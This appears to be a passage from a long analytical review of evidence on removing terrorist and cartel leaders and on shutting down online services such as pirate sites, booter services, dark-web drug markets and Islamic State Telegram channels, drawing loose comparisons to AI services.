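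He also found that killing a leader raised the chance of the group ending by about 38 percentage points, while the 3-point rise after a capture was not statistically significant. Yet the cases he uses to show that removal can work are captures, of Guzmán by Peru in 1992 and of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by Turkey in 1999. Price's summary reports no clear difference between the two methods.

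### Do older groups withstand the loss better?

Jordan and Price agree that they do. The Dish reports Jordan's finding in 2009 that removing leaders became more counterproductive as groups aged. Price estimated the decline with a formula,

hazard ratio = exp(2.17 − 0.073*t*),

in which *t* is time in years. In a group's first year *t* is 0 and the ratio is 8.8, which means that losing its leader makes the group almost nine times as likely to end. The ratio is 8.1 a year later and 4.2 after ten years. Price writes that there may be no effect at about twenty years, but his formula still gives 2.0 at that point and doesn't reach 1, the value for no effect, until about year 30. He may mean that the estimate for twenty years is too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

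It is also unclear whether the effect in Price's formula shrinks with a group's age when it loses its leader or with the years since the loss. His advice that governments go after leaders early and spend less on hunting them as a group ages assumes the first, but he also describes the effect as falling with each year after the loss. If a group loses its leader in its third year and is still fighting in its fifteenth, a weak effect in year fifteen may only mean that the group has recovered. That is little evidence of what happens to a group that loses its first leader in its fifteenth year.

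Johnston found no sign that long wars were harder to end by removing leaders. A successful removal raised the chance of government victory by 46 percentage points in campaigns of more than ten years and by 28 points in shorter ones. Only 27 observations came from long campaigns, and the 18-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The length of a war is also an imperfect guide to the age of the group fighting it. His result is a reason to doubt the age effect, but it is too weak to rule the effect out.

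### Jordan's second dataset

For her 2019 book, Jordan collected data on 1,276 killings and arrests of leaders between 1970 and 2016. Groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that had not, and their activity did not fall significantly on average. She argues that bureaucracy, popular support and certain ideologies help groups survive.

Johnston presents the Shining Path as a group crippled by Guzmán's capture. According to Miller's (2023) review, *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan's book attributes the group's decline mainly to poor organisation and the loss of local support. Both explanations could be true, since a group that is losing supporters has fewer people from whom to choose a new leader.

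Jordan's larger sample does not solve the selection problem because it contains only successful removals, so she could not compare them with failed attempts as Johnston did. Writing about the book in *No Silver Bullets*, the political scientist Megan Stewart points out that most of the removals were in just nine organisations. Groups that expect to lose leaders may prepare by protecting them better or agreeing on successors in advance. Some of the resilience that Jordan attributes to a group's ideology could therefore have been learned from repeated attacks.

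Craig Whiteside, another reviewer, challenges Jordan's figures for al-Qaeda in Iraq. She used the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 68 attacks by the group in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. Whiteside collected 1,104 statements that the group issued in 2006 alone, over 90% of which claimed at least one attack. A US air strike killed the group's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006, so the database makes it look as if attacks almost stopped in the year he died. The bad data favour the view that Jordan rejects, and Whiteside thinks better figures would have strengthened her argument.

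Johnston's counts of attacks came from the same database, which attributes 36% of attacks to unknown groups, according to Price. This is a good reason to trust findings about whether groups ended more than findings about how often they attacked.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

The studies differ in what they counted and in what they compared it with.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
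|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Collapse, with a two-year test | Groups that kept their leaders | 53% collapsed, against 70% |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Yearly risk of ending | Groups that had not yet lost a leader | Risk 3.6 to 6.7 times as high |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | End of the war or government victory that year | Failed attempts | Up 27 points and 32 points |
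| Jordan (2019) | 1,276 removals, 1970–2016 | Survival and activity | Groups that kept their leaders | No significant average effect |

Some of these results could be true together. Suppose a group would have carried out ten attacks a year for ten years if it had kept its leader. Instead, it loses its leader and carries out twenty attacks a year for six years before falling apart. Price would record a shorter life, but the total number of attacks would rise from 100 to 120.

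Price and Jordan also define "leader" differently. Price counted only top leaders and recorded 204 removals, or about 1.6 for each group that lost a leader. Jordan also counted senior figures below the top and recorded 1,276 removals across roughly 180 groups, or about seven per group. According to Miller, Jordan found that removing top leaders reduced terrorist activity more than removing people in the next tier. The average effect across both tiers should therefore be smaller than the average for top leaders alone.

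An average that gives each removal equal weight will mostly describe the groups that were hardest to destroy. A group can lose a second leader only if it survived the loss of the first, and by the seventh it has proved unusually durable. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates account for 288 of Jordan's cases, nearly a quarter of the total.

Price's and Johnston's estimates are closer than their different measures suggest. A war in Johnston's data had about a 9% chance of ending in a given year. Adding the 28 percentage points from his comparison with years without an attempt to remove a leader gives 37%, about four times the usual chance, which is within Price's range. This is only a rough check, because the end of a war isn't the same as the end of a terrorist group. Both estimates may also be too high if governments are more likely to catch leaders when the government is already winning.

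The evidence suggests that losing its top leader makes a group somewhat more likely to end soon afterwards. Johnston's comparison deals with selection better than the others, though not completely, and Price found an effect in the same direction with a different method. Jordan's results give little reason to expect much from a fifth or sixth removal. Even on Johnston's figures, about six in ten wars would continue beyond the year in which the rebels lost their leader.

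### Hezbollah after September 2024

All these datasets end before Israel's campaign against the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On 27 September 2024, an Israeli air strike killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the group since 1992. About a month later, Hezbollah named his deputy, Naim Qassem, as his successor. The group was then about forty years old, and Price expected the loss of a leader to matter only in much younger groups.

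Any judgement about the effect of Nasrallah's death is still early. Under Price's rule, a group has ended only after two years without an attack, so Hezbollah could not have met that test before late 2026. The cause of any decline would also be hard to establish. In autumn 2024, as well as killing Nasrallah, Israel blew up thousands of the group's pagers, killed much of its military command, bombed its weapons stores and sent troops into southern Lebanon. His death is therefore only one of several possible reasons for any permanent decline, and there is no similar group that suffered the other losses but kept its leader to compare it with.

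## Which groups survive the loss of a leader, and what happens to violence?

Israel killed Nasrallah's predecessor as leader of Hezbollah, Abbas al-Musawi, in 1992. Freeman notes that critics of leadership targeting cite the case because the group went on attacking Israel. According to Freeman, a leader can be important for inspiring people to take risks, through charisma or by setting out the group's beliefs, and for directing operations by choosing strategy, targets and allies. Losing someone who does both should hurt a group most. Freeman expects leaders to matter less in both respects as their groups grow, though a new leader sometimes reverses the trend.

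Jordan's three sources of resilience, which are bureaucracy, popular support and certain ideologies, cover similar ground. Other researchers add allies.

### Rules, staff and independent cells

One person can supervise only so many others, so a growing group can appoint heads of department or let local cells decide for themselves. Hezbollah has a secretary general, a governing council and separate divisions for fighting, social programmes and politics. If the secretary general dies, the council still exists and the division heads still know their jobs. Jordan adds in The Cipher Brief that groups with this kind of hierarchy have clear procedures for choosing a successor. Independent cells can carry on after a leader's death because they did not take orders from him.

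In *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, Rowlands and Kilberg (2011) sorted 249 groups into four structures and estimated how many attacks followed the loss of a leader. Each group had attempted at least ten attacks between 1970 and 2007.

| Structure | How it works | Example | Attacks after losing the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No formal leadership | Earth Liberation Front | Fell after a natural or accidental death, with no clear change otherwise |
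| All-channel | Flat, with many links among members | Weather Underground | 2.8 times as many in the year after a killing |
| Hub and spoke | Clear leader, but local commanders have much of the control | Al-Qaeda | Fell after a capture, killing or exile, by almost 90% in some cases |
| Bureaucracy | Specialised, like an army | Palestine Liberation Organization | No clear change after a capture or exile |

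The results for bureaucracies and hub-and-spoke groups fit the theory. In a bureaucracy a deputy takes over, while a hub-and-spoke group relies on its leader for coordination and has no hierarchy to replace him. Rowlands and Kilberg suggest that killing a leader in an all-channel group provokes reprisals but does little to reduce the group's capacity.

There is reason to be cautious about these figures, however. Four structures, four kinds of removal, two ranks of leader and two time lags make 64 possible combinations, and about three would look statistically significant by chance. Some of the results are also hard to explain. Attacks by bureaucratic groups almost doubled the year after a senior commander was captured, but fell by almost half after one was killed.

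A typical group had a 4.5% chance of ending in any year. The chance was nearly five percentage points higher for market and all-channel groups, which had no strong centre. So lacking a strong centre did not help a group last, even if it made the loss of any one person less important.

Rowlands and Kilberg found no group structure in which losing a leader reliably brought the group to an end. Their one significant result, for the capture of senior figures in all-channel groups, came entirely from the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, a paramilitary organisation that stopped operating in 2006. On average, losing a leader had a larger effect on attacks than on survival. Groups that had lost a leader in the previous two years carried out about 62% of the attacks otherwise expected, a result of borderline significance. Losses more than two years earlier made no difference.

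### Popular support and beliefs

A group with local support can still get money, recruits and hiding places from local people after its leader dies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* adds that religious and separatist groups often have more of this support. Their beliefs also tend to be rooted in the community, so those beliefs depend less on the leader. In Freeman's example, Irish Catholics didn't need an original thinker to persuade them to resist British rule.

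Popular support is hard to measure, so researchers use substitutes such as size and ideology. Neither of the two studies discussed here is a good test of support itself. Jordan found that removing leaders was unlikely to weaken large groups, separatist groups or older religious ones. Rowlands and Kilberg expected a group's peak size to reflect its base of support, and larger groups to last longer. Instead, the yearly chance of ending rose by 1.2 percentage points with each step up in size. Their result covers endings in general, including those with no loss of a leader, and a group's peak size is a poor guide to its support in the year its leader died.

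An ideology can outlive its author if followers can learn it from books, rituals or recordings. Osama bin Laden's writings and videos let people act for al-Qaeda without meeting a member. Jordan and Price disagree about whether religious groups have this advantage. In Price's summary of his research, republished by Fair Observer, religious groups were 80% less likely to end than nationalist ones on the basis of ideology alone, but almost five times more likely to end after losing a leader.

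Price's two figures are compatible, because a sect may last for decades under a revered founder and then fall apart without him. The category "religious" also covers very different groups. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, depended on a living guru, while bin Laden's followers could download his speeches. A better test would compare groups by how much their followers need the leader to learn and interpret the group's beliefs.

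### Allies outside the group

A group can have many allies or none, whether it is a strict hierarchy or a loose collection of cells. Allies can provide weapons, money and a safe haven, and Kahn cites several studies that found groups with allies last longer. After a leader's death, an ally might shelter the survivors or train replacements.

A group with rich allies may last longer whether or not anyone kills its leader, so those studies don't show that allies help a group survive the loss of its leader. Milton and Price (2020) tested that claim in *Too central to fail?*. They combined records of leadership decapitation with a dataset by the political scientist Brian Phillips that tracks terrorist groups' relationships over time. Their measure, Allies' Ties, appears from its name to describe how well connected a group's allies are, rather than just how many allies it has.

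The model includes an interaction term, which lets the effect of losing a leader vary with the group's ties. In the survival analysis that Price used in his earlier work, this means that

hazard ratio = exp(*β* + *γn*),

where *n* is the group's score for ties, *β* is the effect of losing a leader when *n* is zero, and *γ* is the change in that effect for each extra point. If ties protect a group, *γ* is negative. With invented values of *β* = 1.3 and *γ* = −0.1, losing its leader makes an isolated group 3.7 times as likely to end in a given year. For a group with a score of ten, the ratio is only 1.3.

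Milton and Price found that well-networked groups withstood decapitation better. Al-Qaeda had an unusually high score for ties, but leaving it out did not change the main results. The finding was less secure in a Cox model they ran as a check, where the interaction between decapitation and ties narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. That model assumes that each factor multiplies a group's risk of ending by the same amount at every age, and the world-region variables violated this assumption. When Milton and Price removed those variables, the interaction became significant again.

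This is the most direct evidence that allies protect a group that has lost its leader, but it doesn't prove that the alliances are responsible. Groups may prefer to ally with organisations that are already rich and well run, which would probably cope better with losing a leader anyway.

Alliances can also spread the effects of an arrest. PoliSciData summarises a study that used Price's list of leadership losses and data on attacks from 1970 to 2008. After one group's leader was captured, other groups carried out fewer operations, with a larger drop among that group's allies. An alliance could therefore help the targeted group survive while making its partners more cautious.

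### When fighters no longer obey

A surviving group may become more violent, or violent in a different way. Turner (2015) reports in *Targeted Killings* that violent attacks increase after the loss of an inspirational or operational leader, while suicide bombings decrease. One possible reason is that an experienced leader may know that killing civilians reduces support for the group, while a young fighter may want revenge, loot or promotion.

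A new leader usually has less authority than the old one. He may also be reluctant to give orders, since messages and meetings can reveal where he is. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, tested whether this loss of control leads to more attacks, using data on US drone strikes on 13 groups in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Like Johnston, she compared successful attempts to kill leaders with failed ones.

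Press reports described 137 strikes as aimed at named leaders, but a Stanford University project that profiles militant groups recognised the targets as leaders in only 45. Rigterink used the smaller number because officials have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of people they have killed. Of these 45 strikes, 15 killed the leader and 30 missed. She compared how each group's attacks changed after a hit and after a miss, allowing for lasting differences between groups and for events that affected all of them in a given month.

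After a miss, groups carried out about seven attacks a month. After a hit, attacks were 47.7% higher in the second month, 70.3% higher in the third and 52.5% higher in the sixth. There was no significant change in the other months, and the effect had disappeared after month seven. The increase was not followed by a significant drop, as it would have been if groups had only brought forward attacks they had already planned.

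Attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks both rose, which suggests that some fighters were acting against their leaders' wishes. New splinter groups and fighting between militants also became more common, though the data contain only about 40 cases of such fighting. Claimed attacks and attacks on military targets increased too, which suggests a different motive, because a group would want both if it was trying to avenge its leader or prove it was still strong.

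The main result depends on which attacks are counted as al-Qaeda's. Rigterink counted 1,849 over the period, including those by its branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere. Only 44 were by al-Qaeda itself or its branch in the Indian subcontinent. When she counted only those 44, the increase in attacks after a hit disappeared.

Rigterink includes the branches because leaders in Pakistan tried to control them. But she also reports that al-Qaeda in Iraq ignored orders to stop beheadings and other tactics that were losing it support. Killing a leader in Pakistan can't have done much to loosen his control over people who were already disobeying him. She found the largest increases in the two groups she classed as centrally controlled, al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but only seven of the hits were on these groups, six on al-Qaeda and one on the Taliban. The study gives good reason to take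 loss of control seriously, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

### Mexico's cartels

Drug cartels compete for territory and routes, so removing a boss can set off a fight among his deputies or tempt rivals to attack. Even if the drug trade continues, as Price expected, it may become more violent.

Calderón, Robles, Díaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, studied the government's campaign against cartel leaders after 2006. They used the synthetic control method to compare places that lost a leader or lieutenant with combinations of unaffected places that had closely matching levels of earlier violence. Removing leaders increased both cartel-related killings and homicides in the general population. Most of the rise in cartel-related killings came in the first six months, while the rise in other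 homicides lasted longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places important for transporting drugs.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, used the dates of cartel leaders' captures, monthly homicide figures and records of where each cartel operated. Homicides rose substantially in the municipality where the capture took place and stayed higher. They also rose significantly, though less, in other municipalities where the same cartel was present, so the violence is unlikely to have been only a local reaction to the raid.

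In July 2024, US authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, after he arrived by plane with Joaquín Guzmán López, a son of his former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Zambada said that Guzmán López had kidnapped him. In September, open fighting began in Sinaloa state between Zambada's faction and one led by El Chapo's other sons. The alleged betrayal was a reason to fight in addition to the loss of a leader, so the case can't show how much violence would have followed an ordinary arrest.

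Many smaller organisations can also replace a leading one. Rowlands and Kilberg cite research by Michael Kenney on Colombia, where US officials celebrated the end of the big cartels while smaller, more dispersed networks took over the drug industry.

### Pressure on many members

Some supporters of targeted killing accept that one death may achieve little and argue for removing members faster than the group can replace them. Suppose a group has 20 bomb-makers and can train four more each year. Losing two a year would cause no shortage, but losing ten a year would leave only two bomb-makers after three years. A study that counted only the loss of top leaders would miss this effect.

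Asfandyar Mir argues for sustained pressure in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), which examines the US drone campaign in Waziristan, Pakistan, from 2004 to 2014. He says success depends on a government's ability to find its targets and act quickly on what it learns. According to the journal's summary, he attributes the results in Pakistan to drones, local partners and swift action.

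The threat of strikes can also disrupt the work of leaders who are never hit. Rigterink cites Mir's finding that leaders gave up communication devices, stopped attending meetings and lost contact with their fighters for months.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the effect of the whole US drone programme by comparing areas where drones were allowed to fly with areas where they were not. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area. That area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme began, so the estimated drop in attacks was roughly 43% to 62%.

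These results are compatible with Rigterink's because the two studies measured different things. Mir and Moore measured the effect of the whole programme, including surveillance and the fear of being hit, in one part of Pakistan. Rigterink measured the additional effect of killing a leader once a strike had been launched, and counted the group's attacks worldwide. The increase she found came mainly from countries other than Pakistan and Afghanistan. A campaign could make the border region safer even if a leader's death led to more attacks elsewhere.

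It is less clear how long the benefits last. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, found some evidence that strikes disrupt terrorist groups, but none of long-term effects. They had no data on whether the strikes increased recruitment.

Jordan doubts that repeated strikes will defeat groups such as Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which have both popular support and some bureaucracy. When she wrote in The Cipher Brief, the United States had targeted nearly 60 Islamic State operatives since the summer of 2014, and the group remained a major threat. But it had also lost a great deal of territory, so its survival doesn't mean it was as strong as before.

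A campaign that also targets lower-ranking leaders may further weaken control over fighters. Mines, Milton and Jadoon (2022) argue that top leaders hand day-to-day duties to lower-ranking ones for safety, so losing the lower-ranking leaders should weaken that control more. They examine this argument using weekly data on attacks and leadership losses in 72 districts of Afghanistan, where Islamic State's Khorasan branch was active. If they are right, the leaders whose loss most disrupts a group may also be the ones preventing indiscriminate killings.

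### Where one removal worked, and where it failed

Guzmán's capture in Peru is one of the clearest successes. His group, the Shining Path, lacked several of the protections described above. Freeman points out that it had no successor ready, had attacked political parties that might have supported it, and never gained international backing. In one of Rowlands and Kilberg's before-and-after comparisons, the average number of attacks by hub-and-spoke groups fell from about 53 to fewer than 8 after leadership losses. Much of that drop came from the Shining Path, but the result held when they excluded it.

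The killing of bin Laden in 2011 did much less damage. His ideas were already circulating, he had sought a wide range of allies, and many of al-Qaeda's cells could operate without him. Jordan argued in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that his death was unlikely to cause a significant decline. She later reported that al-Qaeda had kept gaining affiliates, some of which carried out many attacks. The contrast with Guzmán fits the theory, but the two groups differed in too many ways to show which protection mattered most.

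Removing a leader can also end a chance to negotiate, because a peace agreement needs someone who can make fighters keep to it. Hakimullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly ready to take part in peace talks when a US drone strike killed him. The group then split over whether to hold talks, and its attacks increased sharply.

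## What happened when central websites and online services were shut down?

Online services resemble AI services more closely than armed groups do. Someone whose pirate film site disappears can open another within minutes, much as a customer of one AI model can put the same question to a rival. A fighter can't replace a commander that easily. Operators can also copy software and data, so the owner of a seized website may need only a backup and a new address to reopen, whereas nobody could copy Guzmán's authority over the Shining Path. But these sites are cheap to run, while a leading AI model needs a great deal of compute.

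Researchers can count visits, posts and attacks week by week, so they have better data on closures than political scientists have on guerrilla wars.

### Blocking one pirate site, then many

British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, when it was the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. They ordered blocks on 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The six providers that had to comply served 98% of the market. The blocks stopped British customers from reaching certain addresses but left the films online, and people could get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

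Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three waves using records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. Because the blocks applied to everybody, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, whom the blocks affected much less. They had individual records on 24,620 people over seven months for the 2014 wave, but the company supplied only averages for ten groups of users for the earlier waves.

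Each wave kept most people off the sites it covered. Visits to The Pirate Bay fell by 80% to 95%, depending on the group. The article reports an 88% fall in 2014, but no group in its table reduced its visits by more than 82%.

After the block on The Pirate Bay alone, its heavy users turned to VPNs and other torrent sites, which help people download files from each other. They did not watch more on paid services, except perhaps in the first month. The block on 19 sites increased affected users' visits to paid services such as Netflix by 8%, and the block on 53 sites increased them by 7% to 12%.

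At the lower 2014 estimate, a block multiplies a person's use of paid services by

exp(0.0104*T*),

where *T* is the number of visits a month that the person used to make to the blocked sites. Ten visits a month give an increase of 11%. The effect is small in absolute terms, because people visited paid services only two or three times a month. The average affected user made one extra visit every four to six months.

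It is less clear how much piracy fell. In 2014, visits to pirate sites that remained open fell too, but heavy users had already been cutting down before the block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of that effect. Their figures also don't establish their claim that blocking a single site is like cutting one head off the Hydra, with "no curb on pirating activity". Before the 2012 block, the heaviest users made 231 visits a month to The Pirate Bay and 80 to other torrent sites. Afterwards they made 12 and 103. Most of the lost visits did not move to other torrent sites, though people may have downloaded more films per visit.

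### Why the number of sites might matter

Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites works because it makes piracy harder to learn and to find. Suppose there are 20 equally popular pirate sites and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. Blocking one site leaves every user with at least two familiar ones. Blocking ten leaves 11% of users with none, and blocking 19 leaves 85%. Those users have to search for an unfamiliar site, which may carry malicious software, so they may find it easier to subscribe to Netflix.

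The 2013 results count against another possible explanation, that a large wave of blocks makes people afraid of punishment. That fear should have reduced visits to both unblocked cyberlockers, which store pirated files, and unblocked torrent sites, but visits fell only at the cyberlockers. The courts had blocked several sites that listed links to cyberlockers, so the films stored there became harder to find.

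The comparison between one site and many is also weakened by the waves happening in different years. Netflix arrived in Britain in January 2012, four months before the first block. By 2013 more people knew about it, so some of the later success may have come from a better legal alternative. Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each wave and warn that people may have found new pirate sites later. Their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, although they report that they worked without outside oversight.

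Other closures suggest that the effect depends on whether the authorities remove the material or only a route to it. Danaher and colleagues review studies of Megaupload, a file-hosting site that held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files. After it closed, studios' digital film revenues rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. Kino.to, a German site, mainly listed links to films stored elsewhere. After it closed, new link sites appeared and legal viewing did not increase. With an AI model, the weights are the material, and a website that hosts the model is only one route to them.

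### Closing the sellers of online attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect opponents from online games.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, measured police action against them using decoy computers that attackers mistake for useful equipment. The decoys record who is under attack. The researchers fitted a model in which

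log(expected weekly attacks) = trend + season + *β* × *D*,

where *D* is 1 during the weeks when an event seems to have an effect and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in attacks is exp(*β*) − 1. In December 2018 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) seized 15 booter addresses and announced three arrests. The estimate of *β* was −0.393, which means that attacks fell by 32%. The fall lasted ten weeks.

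Closing a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018 had a smaller effect. Attacks fell by 21% after a delay of two weeks and recovered three weeks later. Several smaller booters had been reselling Webstresser's attacks and apparently stopped working when it closed. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, probably in revenge. The longest reduction came after HackForums, a popular hacking forum, banned booter advertisements in October 2016. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, even though the ban closed no booters.

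These figures suggest that wider disruption lasts longer, but the method weakens the evidence. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the expected level, then matched them to events. About a dozen court cases, arrests and closures took place in the three years they modelled, so a chance dip would often have fallen near one of them. One of the largest falls, 40% for eight weeks, followed a court sentence and other actions rather than a mass closure.

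Customers moved quickly to other sellers. The FBI closed two of the three largest booters in 2018, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the same operation, describes one seized booter that had registered a spare address six months earlier. The new site was among the world's million most visited within three days, and customers could log in with their old passwords.

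### A bigger operation against the same market

In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 they seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost addresses in December. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and recorded every visit to the seized addresses.

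After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned and 23 stayed closed. Half of those that returned did so within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically in under two days. Those that had been shut down before could set up a new address faster, reopening a median of one hour after registering it.

The revived sites looked much like the old ones but attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits. Some customers may not have known where else to look, since 75% of visitors to the seized addresses tried only one of them. Even so, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks of the first wave of seizures. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

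The size of the first fall is uncertain. Vu and colleagues give a range of 20% to 40% across four datasets, but converting their model coefficients with the formula above gives 13% to 43%. The timing of the seizures adds to the uncertainty because attacks often decrease around Christmas anyway. In one dataset, the estimated fall was 39% after the seizures and 37% at Christmas 2021, when there were no mass seizures. In another, it was 16% after the seizures and 18% at Christmas 2021. The other two datasets show no significant fall at Christmas 2021, which is some evidence that the seizures had an effect of their own. Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper limit on that effect.

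Visits to seized and revived booters stayed low while attacks recovered. One possible reason is that the people who left had launched few attacks. In a hypothetical week, 900 casual customers launch one attack each and 100 committed customers launch 20 each, for a total of 2,900. If every casual customer left, the booters would lose 90% of their customers but only 31% of their attacks. Attacks could then return to their old level if the committed customers launched more, or if new booters attracted new people. The data don't show which happened, though Vu and colleagues found that small new booters accounted for the recovery. The two largest sellers, which accounted for more than half of all reported attacks, had survived both waves.

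### Drug markets and a police trap

In November 2014, US and European police closed several dark-web drug markets, including Silk Road 2.0, in Operation Onymous. Buyers and sellers could move to Agora and Evolution, two other large markets that stayed open. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, concluded that the operation's effects were limited in time and scope. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices did not rise. This suggests that buyers could still find enough drugs, though demand might have fallen along with supply.

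In 2017 Dutch police made use of this kind of movement by secretly taking over a market called Hansa in June and keeping it running. Vu and colleagues recount that when AlphaBay, the largest market, went offline in July, many of its users moved to Hansa. The police closed Hansa later that month, after collecting information about its buyers and sellers.

After Onymous, a buyer could reasonably assume that the police had failed to reach any market still open, but this was no longer a safe assumption after Hansa. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied sellers who moved to Dream Market, the main surviving rival. They found that more sellers took precautions, such as changing their usernames or encryption keys, after Hansa's closure than after earlier ones. A seller who changes identity gives up the ratings that attract customers, and those ratings affected sales in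 Duxbury and Haynie's simulation.

This is good evidence that the operation damaged trust, but not that it caused a lasting fall in drug sales. Dream Market stayed open until 2019, and some of its customers may have been willing to buy from sellers whose names they didn't recognise.

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) used a similar trap against booters, setting up fake ones before the seizures of December 2022. People who registered with them received a warning instead of a way to launch attacks. The fake sites had about 7,000 visits in two months, but became mostly inactive about a week after their peak. On HackForums, more people expressed fear of arrest and fewer claimed that booters were legal. In the two months after the seizures, messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300. Some owners looked for buyers for their software or for ordinary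 programming work. Vu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures because both happened at about the same time.

### Islamic State on Telegram

Islamic State's main outlet for propaganda was Telegram, a messaging app on which anyone can run a public channel, until Telegram and Europol, the European Union's police agency, carried out a mass removal on 21 and 22 November 2019. Telegram said it removed more than 5,000 accounts and bots in two days, compared with a typical 200 to 300, according to CyberScoop. Dozens of channels run by the group's Nashir News Agency went silent overnight, as the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* reported, although the group still published a few statements.

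*How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, 2021) compared this operation with a smaller one in October 2018, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 removals had only a modest effect. After the 2019 removals, the number of posts fell sharply and was still low when the study, published in January 2021, was written.

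The group's supporters tried harder to rebuild the second time, creating 105 new channels after the 2019 removals, compared with 12 after those of 2018. But the new channels lasted an average of 14 days, while the earlier ones had lasted 302. The new channels posted 12 times as often while open, perhaps because their owners expected to lose them. The 2019 removals came only 13 months after the first, so they may have lowered the 302-day average by closing channels that were still running.

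CREST, the British research centre that published the study, attributes the short life of the later channels to sustained pressure. It concludes that removals work when authorities coordinate and sustain them and combine them with ordinary police work. CREST gets some of its money from the British security and intelligence agencies and the Home Office, which have an interest in whether such operations work. The data support a lasting fall on Telegram, but they can't separate the effect of deleting channels from that of police action against the people who ran them. Islamic State had also lost its last territory in Syria that year, and al-Baghdadi had died less than four weeks before the removals. Either event could have reduced propaganda.

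Supporters also moved to other services, experimenting with Twitter, Rocket.Chat, TamTam, nandbox and Hoop Messenger, and some tried chat services built for blockchain developers. The study's published summary doesn't show how much they posted on these services, so the fall on Telegram overstates the fall across the internet by an unknown amount.

Audience figures measure reach better, but few are available. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, found that an Islamic State video from early November 2019 had 37,000 views on Telegram, while one from January 2020 had over 21,000, about 43% fewer. But the first was a full-length feature and the second came from the group's West African branch, so they may have appealed to different audiences.

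### Comparing the four cases

The cases differ in both the size of the fall and what recovered.

| Closure | First effect | Recovery | Movement | What stayed lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Visits to it fell 80–95% | None in three months | Other torrent sites and VPNs | Visits to The Pirate Bay |
| 19 and 53 pirate sites, 2013–14 | Visits to them fell by about 80% or more | None in three months | Paid services; also VPNs in 2013 | Visits to blocked sites and some others |
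| 15 booter addresses, 2018 | Attacks fell 32% | Ten weeks | Largest surviving booter | Number of large rivals |
| 49 booter addresses, 2022 | Attacks fell 13–43% | About six weeks | Small new booters | Visits to revived booters |
| Operation Onymous, 2014 | Several markets closed | Effects limited in time | Surviving markets | No clear lasting loss |
| AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Largest market closed | Total sales unclear | Hansa, then Dream Market | Trust in surviving markets |
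| Jihadist channels on Telegram, 2019 | Posts fell sharply | None by the time of the study | TamTam, Hoop and others | Posts on Telegram |

Closing several services at once seems to help, but the number closed does not reliably predict the effect. Police seized more than three times as many booter addresses in 2022 as in 2018, yet the effect lasted no longer. Which services stayed open probably mattered more. The two biggest booters kept working throughout the 2022 operation, and Agora and Evolution survived Operation Onymous.

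Film pirates also had a legal alternative, which the other groups lacked. If they couldn't find a pirate copy, they could pay for Netflix and watch much the same film. No lawful service will knock a rival offline, so demand for attacks remains when booters close. This could explain why the later website blocks changed behaviour for at least three months while attacks recovered in weeks, but no study has compared the two kinds of service directly.

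Repeated shutdowns do not work by themselves either. The second wave against booters achieved less than the first, perhaps because the least committed owners had already left. Police were still seizing booters in April 2026, when they took another 53 addresses (The Hacker News, 2026). On Telegram, pressure was almost continuous, and the company could delete a replacement channel without a court order or a foreign registrar's help. The difference between the two cases may come from who controlled the service, how quickly they acted, or both.

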